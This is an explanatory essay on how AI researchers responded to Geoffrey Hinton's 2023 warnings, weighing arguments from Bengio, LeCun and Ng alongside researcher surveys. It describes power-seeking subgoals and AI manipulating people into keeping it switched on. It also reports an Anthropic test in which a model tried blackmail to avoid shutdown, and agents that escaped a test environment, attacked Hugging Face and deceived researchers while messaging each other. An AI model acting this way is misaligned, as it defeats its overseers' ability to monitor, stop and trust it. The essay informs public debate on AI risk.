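# How AI researchers reacted to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his warnings

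## What did Hinton warn of when he left Google?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google and began warning publicly that AI systems could become more intelligent than people and take control from them. AI researchers disagreed about the warning, including the two who had shared computing's highest award with him, and they were still arguing about it at the end of 2026.

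Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. A neural network is a program that learns by changing the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Hinton helped establish back-propagation, a procedure that works backwards from a network's errors to find how each connection should change. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. Google then paid $44 million for the company the three had started, and Hinton worked there for a decade, eventually as a vice president and engineering fellow. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. He received a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024.

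### The departure

The *New York Times* broke the news on Monday 1 May 2023, in an interview with Hinton. He said he had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that a part of him now regretted his life's work. The near-term dangers he described included fakes so convincing that people would no longer know what was true, jobs lost to machines, and "bad actors" whom nobody could keep from using the technology. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. But Microsoft had since put a chatbot into its search engine, and Google was now racing to release the same kind of product.

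Hinton objected on Twitter the same day to the article's implication that he had left Google in order to criticise it. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). In a 9 May interview, PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he said that someone who takes a company's money ought to think about its interests when talking to the press, and that he no longer wanted to have to. Asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really." His age was also a factor, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, which reports on a talk he gave at a Massachusetts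 Institute of Technology conference two days after the *Times* interview. Hinton revealed no secrets and did not accuse Google of wrongdoing, so the news was his change of mind rather than any disclosure about the company.

### The danger he singled out

Hinton told PBS that he had mainly been talking about "the existential threat", the chance that AI systems become more intelligent than people and take over. An existential risk is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Hinton worries that this could happen through loss of control over AI, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests.

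Hinton separated this risk from the others on the list. In another interview with PBS, he listed fake news, polarisation and unemployment, remarked that many other people were already discussing bias and discrimination, and said he wanted to talk about "a different risk". Researchers use the term "present harms" for the damage that AI systems already do, including discrimination, surveillance, abusive imagery and exploited labour.

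The AI ethics community mainly studies present harms and who holds power over AI, while the AI safety community mainly studies how to keep capable AI systems from causing severe harm, including loss of control. Hinton had not made his career in either field, but on CNN on 2 May he called the concerns of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru less "existentially serious" than his own.

### From faster learning to loss of control

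His argument starts from how machines learn. For about fifty years Hinton had assumed that the brain was the better learner and that computer models would improve as they came to resemble it. He told PBS that this belief was shaken when PaLM, a Google large language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which had long been his test of whether a machine understood anything. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. His belief was also shaken by a rough comparison. The chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections, while a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot had thousands of times more common-sense knowledge than any one person. Hinton concluded that the machines probably had a better way of getting information into their connections.

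That inference is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot has also read far more than any person could, and a brain uses its connections for much besides storing facts. But the count of connections was only part of Hinton's case. An argument about copying finally convinced him in early 2023.

A company can run one model on 10,000 machines at once. Every copy starts with identical connection strengths, called weights. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how its weights should change, and the copies then pool the changes, so that all of them end up with what any of them learned. This works because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains are wired the same way, so people have to pass on knowledge in sentences, at a rate Hinton estimated at hundreds of bits a second. He estimated the rate for the machines at trillions, about ten billion times faster. He told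 the BBC, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, that it is as if 10,000 people all knew at once whatever one of them had found out.

Companies routinely train large models this way, and it shows that digital systems can gather knowledge on a scale no person can match. Whether they will also reason and plan better than people is a separate question, which Hinton answered by judging where the technology was heading. "Look at how it was five years ago and how it is now," he told the *Times*, and asked readers to project the difference forward.

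Hinton argued that if AI systems become much smarter than people, their makers could not keep them contained, because the systems will have learned manipulation from us. Their training text includes "everything Machiavelli ever wrote", as Brown quotes him, and a system that cannot pull a lever itself can persuade a person to pull it. He added that one can invade a building in Washington without ever going there, evidently alluding to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. He told CNN, in a report that KTVZ carried, that a system that knows how to program will find ways around the restrictions people place on it, and that there are very few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. When Lazarus interviewed him for the *Spectator* that week, the only example he could think of was a baby controlling its mother.

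Hinton argued that a machine might come to seek control through subgoals, which are goals a system adopts to help it reach the goal it was given. He accepted that AI systems lack people's built-in drives, such as hunger and the wish to stay alive. But he said at the MIT conference that sooner or later someone will build systems that can set their own subgoals, and that some versions of ChatGPT already could. Such a system, he argued, would soon learn that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any task. The argument assumes only that the machine is competent and has a task, not that it is malicious or conscious. AI safety researchers had made the same argument for years, calling it instrumental convergence.

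Hinton still makes this argument, but he has refined it. In September 2026 he gave the example of an AI system told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better, and that they were very unlikely to have meant for it to kill them. More intelligence could therefore make people safer, if the system's main concern is their well-being. At present, he said, its main concern is to achieve whatever goal it has. Even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control away from people because "that's the way to get stuff done".

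By then Hinton could also point to a real incident. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their instructions were to work out how to exploit a software flaw. Hinton said they also worked out how to cooperate, and deceived the human researchers to hide what they had done. This is a small-scale example of the subgoal mechanism, since concealment served the task. It falls well short of a system that people can never again stop, and the claim that AI could reach that point still rests on argument.

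### A forecast "without much confidence"

Hinton had quickly changed his view of how soon AI might surpass people. In a 2021 speech to graduates of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which the Daily Times quoted, he said that autonomous weapons frightened him far more than robots taking over, which he thought was "a very long way off". He told the *Times* in 2023 that he used to expect machines smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or even later, but obviously no longer thought so. On 3 May, he told a Twitter user who asked for his new estimate that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence".

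In the same reply, Hinton said that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people and that nobody really knew, "which is why we should worry now". He told PBS that prediction is like looking into fog, where the view is clear for a certain distance and then there is a wall, which he placed at about five years. He thought it was foolish to be either an optimist or a pessimist.

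On the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Hinton said he had once thought that a catastrophe caused by machines smarter than people might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. These figures are not directly comparable with his 2023 estimates, which were for when such machines would arrive.

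### The pause letter, and no solution

In March 2023, some weeks before Hinton resigned, an open letter called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and by early May it had more than 27,000 signatures. Hinton did not sign. The *Times* reported that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he quit. He also objected to the demand itself, telling PBS it was "completely unrealistic" because AI would be too useful for anyone to halt it, in reading medical scans, designing materials for solar cells and predicting floods. At the MIT conference he said that competition between Google and Microsoft, and between the United States and China, was another obstacle. He thought the letter might be a sensible way to get media attention, but that a pause was not a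 sensible thing to ask for.

This seems to conflict with his remark to the *Times* that developers should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. He was treating whether stopping was wise as a separate question from whether it would happen. He told *MIT Technology Review* that stopping might be quite sensible, but that it was naive to think anyone would stop.

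Hinton asked for more money and attention to go to the dangers of AI. He estimated that 99 per cent of spending went into developing AI and 1 per cent into its dangers, and he wanted a split closer to half and half. He expected most of the useful work to come from the companies' own researchers, through many small experiments on systems not yet out of control. He had little else to propose, and told the conference that he would have liked to offer "a nice, simple solution" but had none.

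He did see one reason for hope. He thought a machine takeover would be as bad for China as for America, so rival governments ought to cooperate to prevent it, as they had during the Cold War to avoid nuclear war. But he had also told the *Times* that AI differs from nuclear weapons because nobody can tell whether a company or a country is working on it in secret. Rivals could therefore share an interest in restraint and still be unable to check whether the others were holding back, and Hinton did not say in May 2023 how to solve that problem.

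Hinton has since become more definite. By August 2025 he had turned the mother and baby, the one exception he cited in 2023, into a proposal that developers give AI systems a "maternal instinct" so that they care for weaker humans (Fortune, 2025). The proposal leaves open how to build or test for such an instinct. In September 2026 he called for independent evaluators to test models on the government's behalf, and compared regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. Two months later Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, placed him firmly among those who want to slow development down, a position that differs considerably from his view of the pause letter.

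### What the 10 to 20 per cent means

The risk estimate now associated with Hinton came later than his warning, and both its size and its meaning have changed. In 2023 he first put the chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences at about 10 per cent, and a year later he said 10 to 20 per cent, according to the Chinese column 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026). People now usually cite that range as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades. On *Newsnight*, Hinton addressed a narrower estimate by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic and had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hinton said that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, that 1 per cent would be silly, and that nobody knew how to make a good estimate.

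Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked the range that same month as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton responded in an interview that the *Guardian* published on 13 October 2026, as *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He argued that people would not get on a bus if they heard it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, and that with AI there would be no second chance.

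Huang is right, as Hinton had already conceded, that there are no past cases from which to calculate such a figure. Hinton defends only the rough size of the risk, which may be enough for his purpose, since a danger to everyone's life would call for action at 5 per cent as much as at 20. The bus comparison is weaker, because a passenger can easily wait for the next one, while Hinton himself argued in 2023 that the benefits of AI and the competition to build it would keep anyone from opting out. When Kennedy asked him in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, Hinton gave no percentage but said, "I think there is a significant chance of that."

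## Who agreed with Hinton, and how widely was his worry shared?

Two days after the *Times* interview appeared, Yoshua Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. He thought they differed mainly in temperament, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. He described Hinton as "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself as "more on the optimistic side", and he doubted that telling people "We're doomed" would help.

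They also put different dangers first. Bengio mainly worried that people would use chatbots to destabilise democracies through disinformation and cyberattacks. Hinton had mentioned such misuse but had singled out a takeover by the machines. Bengio supported bolder action than Hinton did, having signed the pause letter that Hinton thought unrealistic.

### Bengio's argument, step by step

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on his website later in May 2023, Bengio argued more carefully than Hinton had in his interviews that humans could lose control of AI. Hinton had commented on a draft. Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and perhaps to the whole species or the biosphere.

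The argument starts from two hypotheses. The first is that human brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, partly because, as Hinton argued, digital copies can pool what they learn.

Bengio then defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, possibly as subgoals of goals people gave it, and acts on them. From all this he derives three claims:

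1. Someone could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and goal-directed. Developers already train less capable goal-directed systems with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for success.
2. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
3. Someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know the principles of superintelligence, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee goals of that kind.

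Bengio concludes only that someone could build a system that could do terrible harm. He concedes that this doesn't mean anyone will build one, or that it will do harm if they do. He needs further reasons to think that anyone would build such a system, and he gives several.

The simplest route is malice. If the recipe became widely available, one person who wanted to destroy humanity would be enough. People found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months of its release. Harm could also come by accident. An army or a company under competitive pressure might give its systems more autonomy, and a system might then adopt a harmful subgoal. Bengio's example is an AI told to fix climate change that designs a virus to kill off much of the population. Hinton used a very similar example in 2026. A system might also learn to cheat to get its reward, and then put continuing to receive it above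 anything people had asked it to do. Bengio compares this to a corporation that lobbies to change the laws meant to restrain it.

The malicious route requires the fewest assumptions about how machines acquire goals, but it depends a lot on who can get the technology. The accidental route is possible even if every developer means well. Bengio proposed to start by banning powerful AI systems with autonomy, roughly those beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. No such ban followed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were the kind of system he had wanted to ban.

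Yoshua Bengio put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent in 2023, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). His timeline for superhuman AI had shortened as sharply as Hinton's, to between 5 and 20 years. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told the US Senate that Hinton believed researchers probably already had the necessary ingredients for human-level AI. Bengio thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing, but this did little to reassure him because he also thought a breakthrough on them could be close.

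### Would other AI systems protect people?

A reader commenting on a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, pointed out that Bengio's three claims leave out every AI system except the rogue one. By the time anyone can build a rogue superintelligence, people will presumably have help from other AI systems that are nearly as capable or more so, and the rogue would have to overpower those too. The commenter had heard this objection more often than any other from sceptics who accept that human-level AI is likely.

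In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio considered whether safe AI systems could defend against dangerous ones. He agreed that a large and varied set of safe systems of comparable intelligence would help, but making those systems safe is itself an unsolved problem. He was most concerned that someone might find a better algorithm, run it on existing computing power and suddenly get a system far ahead of all others. The people controlling it would have "something like dynamite in their hands", and no other system could counter it.

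Defence could also fail without a jump. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that attacking may be easier than defending, and that people may not trust even well-behaved systems with the powers they would need to stop bad ones.

The same FAQ offers a way to see how much hangs on this. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change:

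- A: within ten years, researchers will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend.
- D: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

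The overall risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. For illustration, if a reader puts all four at 50 per cent, the risk is about 19 per cent. If the reader trusts the defences more and raises D to 90 per cent, the risk drops below 4 per cent. The objection about other AI systems is an argument for a high D, but Bengio worded D to cover only existing defences, which excludes the future AI defenders that the sceptics have in mind.

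The objection can lower the estimate a lot, but only for someone who expects AI to improve gradually and the defenders to be trustworthy. The July 2026 incident is slight evidence against trusting the defenders, because hundreds of agents cooperated and deceived the people in charge. But those agents all came from one company and worked on the same task, so the incident doesn't show how systems from rival developers would behave.

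### Why researchers who share values disagree

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he had never said so. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers and identities on the idea that their work was good for society.

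Bengio used the post to examine why he had started worrying so late. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book about keeping control of AI, before it came out. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures, and it took a month or two before its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. The hardest part was that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his own work. He thinks most people in that position will dismiss the thought or find comfort in a reassuring argument.

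He believes this helps explain why rational AI researchers who share humanist values disagree so strongly. The lack of data matters too, because nobody has experience with machines more capable than people, and researchers cannot settle the question with experiments as they are used to doing. Bengio compares the situation to machine learning, where two models can fit the same data equally well and still make completely different predictions about cases the data do not cover.

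Even people who agree on the odds can disagree about what caution requires. Bengio recounts that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought it was conservative to play down a 10 per cent possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. Bengio wants scientists to avoid claims they cannot support, but he wants decision-makers to take precautions anyway.

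These psychological motives don't show who is right. Researchers may dismiss the risk because they want to think well of their work, but fear for a child can make the risk seem greater, and Bengio writes that his 20-month-old grandchild is constantly in his thoughts. He admits that biases probably still affect his thinking, and asks people on both sides to look for theirs.

### The extinction statement and the policy paper

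Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement, released by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, and AI professors from Chinese universities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. No leader of Meta signed, and LeCun, its chief AI scientist, refused.

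The sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about, so people could sign it while disagreeing about almost everything else. The list of names shows that many experts agreed with Hinton, but it can't show what proportion of researchers did, because only people who agreed had a reason to sign.

In October 2023, Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts published a policy paper with more specific demands, including that a third of AI research budgets go to safety. Hinton had asked for something closer to half in May.

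### What did researchers at large believe?

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, wrote on Twitter on 3 May that most AI researchers considered the notion of AI ending civilisation "baloney". Hinton replied two days later that for a long time most people had thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos would prevent something much smarter than people from manipulating them into giving it control.

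Hinton was right that a majority can be mistaken, but so can a minority, and his question about a plan was the stronger part of his reply. Domingos was not the only skeptic. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the "T" in ChatGPT and ran an AI company in which Hinton had invested, told the Associated Press that the warnings relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning". But in a 2022 survey of researchers, which the Center for AI Safety cited in spring 2023, a large minority (36 per cent) believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

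A much bigger survey in October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put a version of the same question to an audience at Harvard. At least half of those who answered gave a figure of 5 per cent or more, and a smaller group gave much higher figures, which raised the mean.

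With other wordings of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought AI as capable as people was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. The typical respondent was optimistic but did not rule out disaster, which fits neither Domingos's description nor the view that the field was generally afraid.

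The exact percentages deserve little trust. The same researchers forecast a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but did not forecast the same chance for every *occupation* until 2116. The two questions mean almost the same thing, yet the answers are about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting.

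More recent publications suggest less alarm among researchers, although their data date from mid-2024. In June and July of that year, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey and received 4,260 usable responses, a rate of about 4 per cent. *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reported the first results, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed them more fully. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers by topic. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

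Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9 per cent saw more risks than benefits. Karanam, a member of the survey team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

That goes further than the data allow. The team counted worries about "alignment and control" as a separate topic, which drew another 4 per cent, and many people would use those words to describe what Hinton fears. More importantly, the question allowed only one worry per person, so someone who puts extinction at 5 per cent may still have named misinformation, which is already here. All 4,260 respondents could have given extinction a 5 per cent chance without changing the 3 per cent figure.

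The probability question has the opposite weakness, because it prompts respondents to put a number on a danger they might never have brought up. O'Donovan and colleagues also object that it assumes researchers can predict the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Answers to the open question show that few researchers have extinction uppermost in their minds, while answers to the probability question show that few dismiss it outright when asked. Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, which was what Hinton was asking for. That finding may be more useful for policy than the other two.

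O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two other surveys with similarly mixed results. In one, of 2,352 AI scientists, the largest group (40.9 per cent) saw both high risks and high benefits. In the other, 76 per cent of 475 members of a leading AI association thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI as general as human intelligence. That is a reason to doubt Hinton's short timeline, but not to doubt that such AI would be dangerous if it arrived. All these researchers answered before the agent incidents of summer 2026, so their views may have changed since.

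### A warning from inside the companies

Jacob Coxon, whose risk estimate Hinton backed on *Newsnight*, had announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". His warning is hard to dismiss as marketing because he left two months before he would have received his shares, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

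Senior colleagues backed Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research and former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The following week Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). A senior Pentagon official rejected Coxon's warning as a "doom loop".

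Some estimates were much higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists estimates of about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70 per cent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The figures do not measure the same thing, because Irving gave no time limit and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These researchers also do not represent the field. They know the newest systems better than outsiders do, but many people take jobs in AI safety because they are already worried.

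On 13 October, a larger group of more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a more practical step, an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems during tests and record escapes (BetaKit, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). A scientist could support this without believing that AI threatened human extinction, because escapes had already happened.

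Bengio had made a more personal appeal five days earlier in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to researchers he had trained or who had learned from his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just given speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, but were not acting as if they believed they had a choice. He also rejected the argument that each company must win because only it can be trusted with the technology.

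Bengio admitted that staff who stay have information and resources that outsiders lack. This is the main difficulty with his advice, because the companies will keep building these systems even if their most careful employees leave. He replied that people could build safer AI elsewhere, and named LawZero, a non-profit he had founded in 2025, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He therefore has an interest in where these researchers go, although LawZero has no shareholders. His appeal also differed from Hinton's position in 2023, when Hinton expected most of the useful safety work to come from the companies' own researchers.

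## Why did LeCun and Ng disagree, and how did Hinton answer them?

Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejected the warning straight away. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, he told *MIT Technology Review* that intelligent machines would bring "a new renaissance for humanity" and that he completely disagreed that they would dominate people just by being smarter. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, Google Brain, was not persuaded either, and said at first that he couldn't see what Hinton's argument was.

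### Would a machine want to take over?

In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from later in 2023, LeCun attributed to Hinton the view that a more intelligent entity "is going to want to take over the world". He replied that intelligence and the wish to dominate are unrelated, and that even among people, the cleverest are mostly not the ones who want to lead. He argued that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that humans have it because of evolution. Orangutans, he said, are clever but not social, and have no wish to dominate anybody. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he had made the same point more bluntly in Paris that June, when he called the idea of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines".

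This is a good objection to the view that ambition comes with intelligence, but Hinton expects machines to seek control only as a subgoal. In July 2025 the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who had spoken to LeCun the day before, put LeCun's views to Hinton on stage (transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, 2025). Hinton answered that someone who wants to get from Switzerland to North America first has to get to an airport. Similarly, he said, an AI agent with almost any goal will work out that more power would help, and that it can't finish the job if someone turns it off. He began to call this a self-preservation instinct, then corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." The orangutan example therefore doesn't settle much, because an orangutan has few projects that more power would help with, whereas companies build agents to carry out projects.

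Another of LeCun's arguments does address this point. He told TIME that designers could hard-wire a system's objectives so that "by construction" it could not produce any output that broke its guardrails. If that worked, a system could not pursue control, however useful control might be. He thought writing the guardrails would be easier than people supposed because it resembled designing laws for people. But this kind of system did not yet exist. Developers train today's language models to behave well and cannot guarantee that they will. The comparison with laws isn't very comforting either, because people and companies often find loopholes.

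By 2025 LeCun was also arguing, in Thompson's summary, that a language model would have bad intentions only if people designed them into it. Hinton replied that a model had tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off, although nobody had trained it to do that. He was apparently referring to a test that Anthropic had staged that year with a fictional engineer. The test is evidence that a model can come up with blackmail as a means to an end, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would succeed against real people who were on their guard.

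### How far away was human-level AI?

LeCun said in Paris that there was "no question" machines would eventually surpass people, but not for many years. He told TIME that large language models were an "off-ramp" from the highway to truly intelligent machines, and that making them bigger and training them on more data would not lead to human intelligence.

LeCun had given some of his reasons in a public conversation with Ng in the spring of 2023. He said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet no company had a car that could drive itself everywhere. A language model trains on about a trillion words, which would take a person 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He concluded that these systems learn quite differently from people and much less efficiently.

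Hinton had decided that the same systems were the better learners. The two claims are compatible, because LeCun was measuring how much a learner gets out of each example, and Hinton how much it can store and share with its copies. Hinton's measure seems more relevant to the question of danger, since a company with a trillion words to train on doesn't need a system that learns efficiently from each example.

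LeCun attributed much of his disagreement with Hinton to their different views of language models. He told TIME that Hinton believes these models are smarter than LeCun thinks they are, and is "a little more optimistic" about how they might lead to human-level AI.

In 2025 Thompson told Hinton that, according to LeCun, the models trained mostly on text, could not plan, and had no world model, meaning an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict what will happen next. Hinton said that they were improving in all those areas and were already very good at persuading people. Thompson then asked about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper in which Apple researchers gave reasoning models harder and harder logic problems until the models failed. Hinton thought that people had drawn "entirely the wrong lesson" from it. He compared the models to a young person who solves an easy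 problem, takes longer over a harder one and gives up almost at once on a very hard one. We would say that this person was not very good at reasoning, he argued, not that they could not reason. Thompson asked whether a system that gives up on hard problems could do real harm to society. Hinton said that it depended on how smart the systems got.

AI systems have since become much smarter. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided the work among themselves, worked for days and found previously unknown software flaws. In September, as Ma notes, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It is no longer reasonable to argue, as LeCun still did in 2025, that systems built on language models are too limited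 to do much damage.

LeCun's narrower claim, that size and data alone would not be enough, may still be right. Since 2023, developers have not only enlarged their models but also trained them with reinforcement learning and let them reason at length before acting. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun has left Meta to start AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds world models for industry. He is acting on his view of language models, but his company also stands to gain if they run into a limit.

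### "You just don't build it"

LeCun also argued in Paris that an advanced AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". He compared the people worrying about AI to someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because turbojets did not exist yet, but engineers eventually made them extremely reliable. He told TIME that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

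TIME's editors added a note to this passage, pointing out that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made aviation safer. Hinton worries about a failure that, unlike a plane crash, would leave nobody able to learn from it.

The analogy also depends heavily on timing. LeCun described the safety of superintelligent AI as a problem "that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody had a good design for such a system. Not having started on safety is normal in engineering when a design is decades away, but it is a reason for alarm when the design is five years away. LeCun's confidence about safety therefore rested largely on his confidence that human-level AI was far off.

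Hinton doubted that an off switch would help. In October 2023 he predicted that a rogue AI would learn to manipulate people into leaving it on (Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*). He had pressed Pedro Domingos on the same danger in May. LeCun's switch does not remove this danger, because a person still has to decide to use the switch.

The July 2026 incident was a partial test. OpenAI shut its agents down, so the switch worked. But one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what that meant. OpenAI restarted its tests, and the agents carried on for more than a week before an alert exposed them. The agents did not have to persuade anyone to leave them running, because nobody realised in time that they needed to be shut down.

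Hinton doubts that companies will refrain from building unsafe systems. In March 2026 he said they were focused on short-term profits and not on where AI would end up (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). After the incident, OpenAI tightened its safeguards and delayed some training, but continued to prepare its next model. This response was more cautious than Hinton's remark would suggest, but much less cautious than LeCun's "you just don't build it".

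### Ng asks for an explanation

Ng had already opposed the pause letter when he spoke with LeCun in the spring of 2023. He favoured more safety research but saw no realistic risk of an AI escape, and he contrasted AI with the viruses that biologists study, which can get out of a laboratory. He said that an AI would have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them in order to escape, which he considered implausible for decades or perhaps centuries. The agents of July 2026 got out of the laboratory without outsmarting humanity, which weakens his contrast with viruses but doesn't prove him wrong about when an AI could outsmart billions of people.

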